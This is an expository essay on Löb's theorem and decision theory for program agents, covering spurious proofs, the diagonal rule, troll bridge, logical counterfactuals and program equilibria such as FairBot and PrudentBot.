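For large enough n, the program returns 1, although nothing in the code seems to favour 1 over 0. If there is a proof that main() returns 1, the program finds it and returns 1, as proved. If there is no such proof, the program returns 0, which would explain why nobody can prove that it returns 1.

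The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any sentence P, if PA proves "if P is provable in PA, then P is true", then PA proves P. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety* that the condition concerns what PA can prove about itself, not what we believe about PA. Anyone who thinks PA is sound accepts "if P is provable, then P is true" for every P, but PA can prove it only for sentences that it also proves. If P is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because if PA could prove its own consistency, it would also prove the contradiction.

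Let P be the statement "main() returns 1". PA can prove from the code that if P has a proof, the program finds it and returns 1. So PA proves that if P is provable, then P is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves P.

The proof of the theorem uses the diagonal lemma to construct a self-referential sentence B, which PA proves is equivalent to "if B is provable, then P". If PA also proves "if P is provable, then P", the following argument can be carried out in PA.

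1. Suppose B is provable. Then "if B is provable, then P" is provable too, because the two are equivalent.
2. PA can check any proof of B, so "B is provable" is also provable.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together make P provable.
4. By the assumption, P is then true. So if B is provable, then P.
5. The conclusion of step 4 is equivalent to B, so PA has now proved B.
6. Since PA has a proof of B, it can prove "B is provable". By step 4, it proves P.

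The program main() checks only proofs up to a fixed length, so Slepnev's version of the argument attaches a length limit to every use of "provable". Step 6 is delicate because the proof of B that PA has just completed must fit within the limit stated in B. It does fit when the limit is large, because a proof can refer to a large number without being nearly that long.

How large the limit must be is still an open question. Levine asks how many symbols the shortest proof of P might need, given a proof of "if P is provable, then P" that is k symbols long. An explicit polynomial bound would let us calculate a limit that is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) weakens one of the assumptions behind the bounded theorem. Earlier work assumed that the formal system can verify a proof with a second proof whose length is linear in the length of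 the first, but polynomial length is enough.

### Why the agent takes the $5

In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "if agent() returns 5, universe() returns 5, and if agent() returns 10, universe() returns 0". If P has a proof within the limit, the agent's search succeeds and the agent returns 5, which makes P true. PA can prove this from the code, so by Löb's theorem P is provable, and the agent takes the $5.

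The proof misleads this agent because the agent returns 5 as soon as it finds a suitable proof and returns 10 only by default. It would not mislead the search that Slepnev described in 2010, which collects every payoff it can prove before choosing. That search would also find the straightforward proof that taking the $10 yields 10. An agent of that kind never rejects an action for which it has found two payoffs, unless one of the proofs barely fits within its limit.

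The agents that Benson-Tilsen analyses, which keep the first payoff PA proves for each action, can also go wrong. Suppose such an agent's list for the $5 starts with 5 and its list for the $10 starts with 0. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the $10, it would also prove that taking the $10 yields 0. The agent would then record 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10, and would leave the $10. So PA proves "if it is provable that the agent leaves the $10, then it leaves the $10". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent leaves the $10. This argument works only if PA can prove which proof the agent would find first, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose search order PA can't determine.

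### Slepnev's misleading proof

Fallenstein was the first to point out the danger of spurious proofs for updateless agents. When Nesov and another LessWrong contributor asked for a formal example, Slepnev wrote one, in the March 2012 post by cousin_it that contains the mutually quined pair X and Q. In this example the agent doesn't search for proofs. Another program, Q, gives it one:

```
def U():
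    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10

def A(P):
    if P validly proves, for some a and u, that
       "if A(Q()) == a then U() == u, and
        if A(Q()) != a then U() <= u":
        return a
    decide by some other method

def Q():
    for text in all_texts:
        if text is a valid proof of X:
            return text
```

The agent's rule looks sensible. It takes action a if it receives a valid proof that a yields u and that anything else yields no more than u. The sentence X has this form, with 1 for a and 5 for u:

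```
if A(Q()) == 1 then U() == 5, and
if A(Q()) != 1 then U() <= 5
```

The second half of X looks false, since U() plainly pays 10 when the agent doesn't return 1. But X is provable:

1. Suppose X has a proof.
2. Q tries every text in turn, so it eventually reaches a proof of X and returns it.
3. A checks the proof, finds it valid and of the required form, and returns 1.
4. U() therefore returns 5, so the first half of X is true.
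5. The second half is also true, because its premise, that A(Q()) is not 1, is false.
6. So if X is provable, X is true.
7. Steps 1 to 6 rely only on the code of U, A and Q, so PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves "if X is provable, then X".
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

Q therefore finds a real proof, A returns 1, and U() returns 5. Checking the proof more carefully would not have helped the agent, because the proof is valid. Slepnev concludes that an updateless agent can't rely on just any source of valid arguments, since whoever selects the arguments can steer it to an arbitrary action.

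### Going wrong by accident

An agent can be misled this way even if nobody intends it. Suppose that U() carries out a long calculation before it returns 10. The proof that action 2 is best has to follow that calculation to the end, so it becomes much longer. The spurious proof for action 1 doesn't involve that part of the code, so its length hardly changes. To save time, a designer might reasonably start the search with whichever action is likely to have shorter proofs, and the agent may then find the spurious proof first. The agent can also choose correctly for a bad reason. If the long calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to action 1, which would then be the better choice.

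In the original five-and-ten problem, an agent that considers the shortest proofs first and acts on any comparison of the two bills takes the $10, because the proof that compares them correctly is very short. The agent loses this protection against misleading proofs when the universe is hard to predict.

Another suggestion is that a real agent can never be certain of its own action, since its hardware might fail. *Embedded Agency* gives two reasons why this often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still apply the same argument to the case where it does. And an agent that assigns a small probability to acting differently may still have unreasonable expectations about what would follow. In the paper's example, an agent always takes the left path because it expects to go right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, in which case it would be insane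 and come to harm in other ways too. This reasoning is faulty because the expected harm comes from the malfunction rather than the path.

A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed a more elaborate method, in which the agent's proofs allow for a small chance that a randomly acting program replaces the agent. Slepnev agreed that this would solve Newcomb's problem if the replacement always affected the prediction and the choice together, but thought this assumption was too strong. Slepnev doubted that the method would work if the replacements were independent.

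### The diagonal rule

Nesov's remedy was to have the agent take any action it proves it won't take. Nesov stated the rule in April 2011 as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". It is usually called the diagonal rule or "playing chicken with the universe". That December, Nesov pointed out that the rule gives a much cleaner result for an agent with a halting oracle, and Slepnev wrote up the model. Its world program, U(), pays the same as the four-line version of Newcomb's problem and likewise calls the agent, A(), for both the prediction and the choice.

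The agent has the source code of both programs. It uses the oracle only to find out whether a formal system S, such as PA, proves a given sentence. Its algorithm has three steps:

1. If S proves that A() does not return a, for some action a, return a.
2. For each action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "A() == a implies U() == u". If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found.

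Two lemmas show that the agent takes one box. The first is that S proves "A() == 1 implies U() == 1000000" and "A() == 2 implies U() == 1000". Both implications follow from the code of U() alone.

The second lemma is that S proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it also proved that returning 1 yields 42. Since 42 is not 1,000,000, S would then prove that A() does not return 1. In step 1 the agent would return 1, so S would have proved something false. (If S had ruled out both actions, the agent would return whichever it checked first, and S would still be wrong.) So if S is sound, step 2 finds only 1,000,000 and 1,000, and the agent returns 1.

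If S is sound, it can't prove that the agent will avoid an action, because step 1 would make the agent respond by taking that action. The agent therefore never acts on step 1, and it never derives an action's payoff from the fact that it won't take that action. This argument relies on the soundness of S, which S can't prove for itself, and Slepnev confirmed to a reader that S can't prove the second lemma.

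With the oracle, the agent no longer needs a limit on proof length. The same proof works for a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs. Nesov at first thought the rule might solve a long-standing problem about counterfactuals, because it gives every action a consistent theory of its consequences. Nesov later found the construction less interesting. Replacing the agent with an equivalent program too complicated for S to analyze would give a similar result, but this requires finding every copy of the agent, which is the hard part.

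Benson-Tilsen is also concerned that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and that an agent able to rewrite its code might not keep the rule. But something equivalent may be unavoidable for an agent of this type, since the highest-first search order that Benson-Tilsen's agents need has the same effect.

### The rule without an oracle

An ordinary program can't check whether a proof of any length exists, but Nesov showed that a limited check can be enough. The honest proofs in Newcomb's problem don't use the agent's code, so we can find their lengths in advance. Let L be the length of the longer one. Suppose the agent examines proofs in order of length and has examined all those up to length L after N steps.

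Before choosing, the agent runs its proof search for M steps, where M is larger than N. If the search rules out an action in that time, the agent immediately takes it. M has to be large enough to cover all proofs slightly longer than 2L.

A spurious proof can mislead the agent only if the agent finds it in the first N steps, so it can be at most L symbols long. Combining it with the genuine proof about the same action would give a proof, only a little longer than 2L symbols, that the agent doesn't take that action. The agent would find this longer proof within M steps and take the action, so the formal system would have proved a falsehood. If the system is sound, no such spurious proof exists, and the agent chooses as expected.

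This agent gets the same guarantee as with the oracle, on the condition that its programmer knows L. This is a serious condition. In Slepnev's example with the long calculation, L grows with the calculation, and a value of M chosen for the short version would no longer protect the agent. (Nesov also suggested turning the rule on a predictor's forecast.)

### What the agent imagines when it considers an action

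The diagonal rule also has a strange effect on the alternatives the agent considers. A model of PA is any collection of objects in which all the axioms of PA are true. The ordinary whole numbers form one model, and non-standard models also contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in all models. So when PA proves "if A() returns 1, U() returns 10", U() returns 10 in every model in which A() returns 1. These models serve as the agent's imagined alternatives.

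Suppose the agent will return 2. The diagonal rule guarantees that there is at least one model in which it returns 1, but that model may be non-standard. Proofs are encoded as numbers, and a non-standard model can contain an extra number that counts as a proof that the agent doesn't return 1, although no such proof actually exists. In that model, the rule makes the agent return 1. The agent is then considering a situation in which it returns 1 only because of a supposed proof that it won't.

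In most problems this does no harm, because the payoff depends only on the action. But suppose that action 2 always pays 5, and action 1 pays 10 unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, in which case it pays 0. A program that simply returns 1 gets 10. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that searches from the best outcome to the worst. It has no explicit diagonal rule but behaves in much the same way, and it gets only 5. If PA proved that action 1 pays 0, the agent could return 1 only after finding another proof that action 1 pays more. PA would then have proved two different payoffs for action 1, and therefore that the agent doesn't take it, so action 1 would pay 0. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that action 1 pays 0, so the agent chooses action 2.

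The agent has no sign that anything is wrong, because PA links each action to exactly one payoff. A stronger formal system would handle this world correctly, but one can write a similar world for that system too.

### A payoff that depends on consistency

PA's consistency is a fact that no choice can affect, so it should make a good test of whether an agent understands what its action would change. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, the researcher Sam Eisenstat makes the payoff depend on it:

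```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A() == 1 implies U() == 10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

We can use Löb's theorem to show that PA proves that action 1 pays 0. Almost everyone believes that PA is consistent and so would say that action 1 pays 10. PA can't prove its own consistency, so one would expect it to leave the payoff open rather than prove that it is 0.

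1. Suppose PA proves "if A() returns 1, U() returns 0", and suppose that A() does return 1.
2. According to its code, A() returns 1 only if PA also proves "if A() returns 1, U() returns 10".
3. The two conditionals together imply that A() does not return 1, so PA proves that.
4. But the search in A() succeeded, and PA can verify a successful search, so PA also proves that A() returns 1.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, and U() returns 0.
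6. So if PA proves "if A() returns 1, U() returns 0", that sentence is true. PA can carry out this argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves the sentence.

The agent returns 2 and gets 5. The diagonal rule would not have prevented this, because PA doesn't prove that A() avoids action 1. PA can't rule out its own inconsistency, in which case the search would succeed and the agent would return 1.

Eisenstat locates the fault in step 2, which reasons from the action back to the successful search that caused it. The inference is valid, but it isn't what people mean when they ask what would happen if they acted differently. A causal intervention blocks this inference by cutting the action off from its causes. Eisenstat's example shows that logic has no good equivalent of such an intervention yet.

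The conjecture in the title came from Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency* and had suggested that proof length might separate genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones. Readers of Slepnev's 2011 post had made similar suggestions, and Slepnev had replied that one could defeat them by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer. Eisenstat's example needs no such change. If A() searches only up to length n, the length of the misleading proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only logarithmically with n, whereas any proof that it yields 10 must be longer than n. Preferring shorter proofs therefore gives the wrong answer. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new version of the conjecture, based on a measure of distance between statements, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

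### Troll bridge

*Troll Bridge*, by Abram Demski, Garrabrant's co-author, turns Eisenstat's results into a story. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through the stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent proves, by an argument like the one above, that the troll will blow up the bridge if it crosses, so it wades.

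Wading is a defensible choice for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode. One reader thought even this certainty was sane, because if the agent crossed, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, and therefore proved its own consistency, which would make it inconsistent. Demski compared this to a chess player who rejects a move without examining it, on the grounds that only a bad player would make it and a bad player would go on to lose.

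An agent that weighs probabilities ought to do better, because it could treat the troll as a small risk. Demski considers such an agent that is certain of everything PA proves. It crosses if it assigns crossing a probability of zero, which is a version of the diagonal rule. It likewise wades if it assigns wading a probability of zero. Otherwise it takes the option with the higher expected payoff. This troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule.

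Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10. The agent then gives crossing an expected payoff of −10, which is worse than wading. It would cross only because of the zero-probability rule, in which case the troll blows up the bridge and crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent wades. It does so however small the loss from the explosion is, giving up a likely gain of 10 even to avoid a loss of 0.000001. This choice is much harder to defend than the caution of the purely logical agent.

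Making the agent cross at random now and then doesn't solve the problem if the troll counts random crossing as a dumb reason. Demski describes a learning agent that crosses safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and never crosses again. A learner that does no logical reasoning can avoid this, as long as it starts out confident enough that crossing is good.

Agents that reason about themselves therefore seem to need something like the diagonal rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule exposes them to trolls. Demski doesn't recommend dropping it, because spurious proofs are much more common than trolls, but allows that the troll bridge may be too hard and that agents may have to accept this weakness. Few agents are likely to meet such a troll, so the example matters mainly as a test for theories of counterfactuals.

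### Other ways to define the alternatives

In a later essay, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes two easy ways to get the agent across the bridge. One is to make its beliefs follow logic less strictly, so that it isn't fully certain of what it has proved. This seems unprincipled, because bringing the agent's beliefs closer to logic would normally be an improvement but here would lead to a worse decision. The other is to give the agent a separate notion of what its action would change, as causal decision theory does, instead of having it treat the action as one more fact to reason from.

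A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* also attributes the problem to using the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual one. On this view, it is unsurprising that proof search sometimes fails, and impressive that it works as often as it does.

One LessWrong contributor proposed giving the agent an explicit pointer to itself. To consider an action, the agent builds a modified copy that takes this action in the present situation and otherwise behaves like the original. It then proves how much that copy receives. In the five-and-ten problem, one copy always takes the $5 and the other always takes the $10. The agent easily proves that the copies receive $5 and $10 respectively, and since neither proof refers to what the original agent does, Löb's theorem causes no trouble.

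A commenter agreed that this works but objected that it is basically a causal intervention, so it might fail on the problems that people developed proof-based agents to solve. It does fail on Newcomb's problem when the prediction comes from a separate program, as in world2(). The modification doesn't change that prediction, so the agent takes both boxes. If the world program instead runs the modified copy for both the prediction and the choice, the agent takes one box. The proposer replied that the aim was only to make very simple decisions work, and that the same tools could be used to build other decision theories.

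Philosophers have studied this problem through functional decision theory, which asks agents to suppose that a fixed function returns something it doesn't. Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most people never need to suppose anything impossible. They don't know exactly which algorithm they follow, so they can read "if my algorithm returned 1" as referring to whichever algorithm they turn out to have, which could have been a different one. The impossible supposition arises only for an agent that is certain which function it computes and certain that it would still compute that function if the output were different. Programs with access to their own source code may well be in this position, so Kocurek's solution is least useful for the agents in world programs.

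For such agents, Kocurek points to several accounts of counterpossibles. Some add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them all by similarity to the actual world. Others extend causal models to cover mathematical facts. Kocurek's own work treats the supposition as a change in what the words mean, so the agent considers an interpretation under which "this function returns 1" is true. The agent would still need to know which interpretations are reasonable. Kocurek leaves open which account is best.

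*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines the alternatives differently. An agent that considers an action it has no chance of taking concludes that it must be in a different universe from the one it believed in. It then evaluates the action using a prior over a set of allowed universes. This avoids conditioning on an event with probability zero, and it makes mutual cooperation a possible equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But what the agent expects from the action depends on which universes the modeller allows and how much weight the prior gives each one.

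Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026) keep an ordinary causal model and restrict which alternatives count for a particular agent. On their account, an agent could have done otherwise only if it could actually have executed some alternative. This condition is natural for an agent with several available courses of action, but harder to apply to a constant program, which has only one possible run.

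## When each program tries to simulate the other

In the four-line world(), the predictor runs the agent, but the agent never runs the predictor. Suppose a programmer lets the agent find out what is in the opaque box by running the predictor:

```
def predictor():
    return agent()

def agent():
    if predictor() == 1:
        return 1
    return 2
```

Calling agent() starts predictor(), which starts another call to agent(), and so on. No call can return before the one it started, and there is no last call. Python stops with an error after about a thousand nested calls, while an ideal machine would run forever. Changing how the agent uses the forecast makes no difference, because the agent never receives one.

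If either program answered without running the other, both would finish. The known ways to avoid the regress come mostly from work on the prisoner's dilemma, where each program is both agent and predictor.

### Programs that read each other's source

The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes a convenient version of the game in a 2026 interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Each player either takes $1 (defects) or gives the other player $3 (cooperates). Both get $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's text and returns C to cooperate or D to defect. They play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

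This is Newcomb's problem with smaller sums and a predictor on each side. Giving the $3 corresponds to filling the opaque box, and the $1 corresponds to the money in the clear box.

Such games date from the 1980s. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues recount in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Ken Binmore suggested in 1987 that players modelled as computer programs could exchange their code before playing, though he still considered cooperation irrational. R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) independently found a program that cooperates with its own copy and that no opponent can exploit. McAfee wrote it in the language of recursion theory and Howard in BASIC. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs in which neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

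### Comparing the texts

The program that all three found compares the opponent's text with its own:

```
def clique_bot(opponent):
    if opponent == my_source:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Here my_source is the program's own text, which it obtains by quining. Two copies cooperate without running each other. Anyone who submits a different program gets at most $1, so the two copies form a program equilibrium.

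Suppose one player adds a comment such as "# final version", which Python ignores. The texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each player gets $1 instead of $3. Critch (2016) uses this example in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* and points out that translating one program into another language has the same effect. People working independently are unlikely to write identical texts even if they have the same idea.

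A program could instead carry a list of acceptable opponents, and two programs could use mutual quining to list each other. LaVictoire and colleagues object that the programmers would still have to anticipate each other.

Looser tests are easy to fool. As Oesterheld remembers it, many programs in an early tournament checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word, and the winning program contained such words but defected anyway.

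### Searching for a proof of cooperation

FairBot, which comes from an unpublished draft by Slepnev, looks for a proof about what the opponent will do:

```
def fair_bot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(fair_bot) == C":
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it. So if PA is sound, FairBot never gives away $3 without getting something back. LaVictoire and colleagues call such an agent unexploitable.

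Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them either gave the wrong answer or had an invalid argument for the right one.

To see why, take two FairBots, X and Y, whose texts may differ. Let A be the sentence "X cooperates with Y" and let B be the sentence "Y cooperates with X".

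1. Suppose PA proves "A and B".
2. Then PA proves B, so X's search succeeds and X cooperates. This makes A true.
3. PA also proves A, so Y cooperates and B is true.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. PA can establish this from the code of X and Y.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

As with Slepnev's 2010 algorithm, neither program runs the other, so there is no endless nesting. The proof doesn't require X and Y to have the same text, so adding comments to one doesn't prevent cooperation. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that the programs can even use different formal systems, as long as the systems share enough theorems for the proof to work. One FairBot could assume that PA is consistent and the other that it is inconsistent, and they would still cooperate.

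The argument would work equally well with C and D swapped. A program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, will defect against its own copy. The programmer therefore has to make the program search for a proof of the good outcome.

### Modal agents and PrudentBot

FairBot is a modal agent, which means that its action depends only on what is provable about how the opponent acts towards it or towards certain simpler modal agents. If PA proves that two opponents act alike against everyone, a modal agent must treat them alike, which gives FairBot's robustness a precise meaning. The text-comparing program isn't a modal agent, because it cooperates with an exact copy but not with a copy that contains an extra comment.

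FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. It gets $3, although it could have had $4 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take advantage of such opponents. PrudentBot cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA, with the added axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

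PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to prove that FairBot meets the second condition. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would also prove that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't prove its own consistency.

LaVictoire and colleagues prove that PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with its own copies and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. A test like PrudentBot's against DefectBot is necessary, because no modal agent that considers only how its opponent acts towards it can both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

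LaVictoire and colleagues think exploiting CooperateBot can seem unkind because people imagine the program as a person. They describe someone with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect others. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't mutate this way. Formally, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would infect their friends in return.

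Oesterheld thinks that whether to exploit CooperateBot depends on where the opponent came from. A strategic player might choose at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, and each later one checks how its opponent treats the one before it. Exploiting CooperateBot could then lead another program to defect, because what looks like a game against CooperateBot might be that program's simulation. This is a good reason for caution when the opponent's author knows the literature, but not when the opponent is a virus.

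No program does best against every opponent. If two modal agents ever act differently against the same modal opponent, then for either of the two, there is another modal agent that cooperates with it and defects against the other.

### Limiting the length of proofs

FairBot as defined above needs a halting oracle. Critch's version searches only for proofs up to a maximum length, which is a fixed number of characters plus an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. If the limit is too small, two such programs find no proof and defect. Critch proves that they cooperate once both limits are large enough, even if the limits differ and different people wrote the programs. It is enough for each program to cooperate whenever it finds a proof, within its limit, that the other will. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* has since expressed the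 theory of these length-limited programs in Lean.

Critch also uses these programs to challenge causal decision theory. As with the twins, the theory implies that either program would have done better by printing D. But if PA is sound, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

In world2(), a programmer could gain by editing agent() alone. A programmer can't gain in this way by editing a program before it plays FairBot, because FairBot reads the edited text. Someone could still gain by altering the printout after FairBot finished reading, but then the program FairBot read would no longer determine the action.

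### Simulating with a chance of stopping

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, keeps the simulation but makes sure that it ends:

```
def grounded_bot(opponent):
    if random() < 0.05:
        return "C"
    return opponent(grounded_bot)
```

Here random() returns a number between 0 and 1. The program cooperates immediately with probability 0.05. Otherwise it runs the opponent against itself and copies the result.

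When two copies play, each call has a 95% chance of starting another. Let N be the average number of simulations nested inside the first call. With probability 0.95 there is at least one, and from there the situation repeats, so

```
N = 0.95 × (1 + N)
N = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19
```

The chain reaches 100 nested simulations only about 0.6% of the time, and it ends with probability 1. The last call returns C, and every earlier call copies it. Two grounded bots therefore always cooperate, although each cooperates unconditionally only 5% of the time.

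Oesterheld compares the grounded bot to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The bot does something similar within a single game, using simulations in place of earlier rounds.

An opponent can exploit the grounded bot slightly. A program that always defects gets its own $1 and, 5% of the time, another $3, for an average of $1.15. This is much less than the $3 it would get by cooperating.

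The same payoffs determine how large the stopping chance, ε, can be before defecting pays. Suppose the opponent defects with probability d, which gains it d dollars on average. The grounded bot runs the opponent with probability 1 − ε and then copies a defection with probability d, so the opponent loses an average of 3 × (1 − ε) × d dollars in gifts. Defecting doesn't pay as long as 3 × (1 − ε) is at least 1, so ε can be at most 2/3. Oesterheld (2022) gives the same bound in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

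### Proofs and simulations together

Simulation has a practical advantage when the opponent is too complicated to prove anything about, such as a large neural network, because one can still run it. But simulation takes more steps as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.001, two grounded bots average 999 nested simulations. Filan objects that most of this work is wasted because it repeats the same exchange, whereas the proof that two FairBots cooperate doesn't involve ε. Oesterheld replies that a clever compiler could detect the pattern, draw the depth at random without making the calls, and perhaps determine that the answer must be C.

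A player doesn't need to know which approach the other has chosen. FairBot and the grounded bot cooperate with each other, and Oesterheld's proof again uses Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves that the grounded bot cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and the grounded bot cooperates too, either immediately or by copying FairBot. So the grounded bot cooperates if PA proves that it does, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove it.

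PrudentBot needs a small change because it requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot with certainty, and the grounded bot cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time. Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with at least some chosen probability. If that probability is 95% or lower, the modified PrudentBot and the grounded bot cooperate with each other. The text-comparing program defects against all of these programs.

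### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

Program equilibria also allow outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that programs that compare their texts can sustain any combination of payoffs that the players could produce by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, provided each player gets at least their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most that player can get when all the others act to keep it low, and in the game above it is $1.

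For example, one player might cooperate 60% of the time while the other always cooperates. The first averages $3.40 and the second $1.80. The second player has no reason to submit a different program, because the first player's program would then always defect.

The grounded bot can't achieve everything that text comparison can, and with three players its simulations can multiply without end. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, each call starts 1.9 new calls on average. Ten levels down, that averages about 600 calls, and the number keeps growing with each level.

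In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) solve this by coordinating when the simulations stop. Every program receives the same list of random numbers. If the first number is below ε, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, itself included, on shortened versions of the list with one or more numbers removed from the front. All the simulations stop when they reach the same number below ε. The program then treats the results as if they were the history of earlier rounds and chooses its action in response. Many of the simulations are duplicates, so storing their results keeps the average running time finite.

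They prove that with such a shared list, simulation can sustain every achievable combination of payoffs in which each player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff. An example with three pirates shows that simulation can't always do this without shared random numbers.

The pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If only pirate 1 defects, pirate 1 gets 14 and the others get nothing. Defecting in return doesn't hurt pirate 1, who is first in line for the loot. A single lawyer doesn't help either, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

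Suppose pirate 1's program defects at random three quarters of the time. The other two programs simulate it using their own random numbers, so they detect defections on different occasions. Even if each hires a lawyer three quarters of the time, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75 pieces. If they defect instead of hiring lawyers, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66 pieces. Cooperating would give pirate 1 only 10.

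Cooper and colleagues show that, under a mild condition about when the programs halt, programs that rely only on simulation can't make full cooperation an equilibrium here without shared random numbers. Programs that compare texts can achieve this because they detect a changed text with certainty. The problem with simulation doesn't arise in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The prisoner's dilemma with $1 and $3 is such a game, so simulation works there even with private random numbers.

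### A predictor with its own aims

Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed rule, and the agent only has to find the best response to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player also has something to gain, and chooses a program based on what the agent is likely to submit. Whether a program is a good choice for either player then depends on the program the other submits.

It also matters whether one player chooses first. If one player has to submit a program before the other, a program that runs its opponent and copies the answer works well, because the second player can see it and does best to submit a program that always cooperates. The second player is in effect facing Newcomb's predictor. If both players choose at the same time, they may both submit the copying program, and neither program will ever return.

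There are also too many equilibria. Two programs that always defect form an equilibrium, and so does the unequal arrangement that pays $3.40 and $1.80. Game theorists often welcome results like Tennenholtz's because they show how much is possible. Oesterheld has mixed feelings, since the results also show that very bad outcomes can be stable and don't predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

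Oesterheld suggests that programs with less information about each other might have fewer equilibria, perhaps only good ones. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* studies programs that receive only a probability distribution over the opponent's possible texts. In its prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that a model of evolution selected. Hiding part of the code could therefore remove good equilibria along with bad ones.

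Program equilibrium also concerns a player outside the game who chooses which program to submit, whereas Slepnev's agent chooses an action from inside the world program. The text-comparing program never considers its payoffs. Submitting it can be a rational choice for the player, but we can't infer from this how a program that does weigh its options should reason when another program is predicting it. Oesterheld considers the relation between these two questions unsettled.

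## When the agent can predict the predictor

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has far more computing power than the agent. The computer scientist Gary Drescher devised a version in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. This problem is usually called "agent simulates predictor", and Slepnev published it in 2011 in *Example decision theory problem*.

### A weaker predictor

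Drescher's predictor can't simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent follows UDT and can fully simulate the predictor. The boxes and payoffs are the usual ones.

1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns the forecast before choosing.
2. The forecast is now a known fact, so it stays the same in the agent's calculations whichever action the agent considers.
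3. With the forecast fixed, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can work through steps 1 to 3 without running the agent. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. Much like a CDT agent, it holds the forecast fixed. A CDT agent does this because its choice doesn't cause the forecast, whereas this agent does it because it has already worked out what the forecast is.

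The predictor's forecast is correct, and so is the agent's calculation of it. This rules out the contradiction a reader of Slepnev's post suspected, in which the predictor is both right and wrong. Oddly, a slower agent that could not simulate the predictor might have proved that one-boxing leads to a full box and collected the million.

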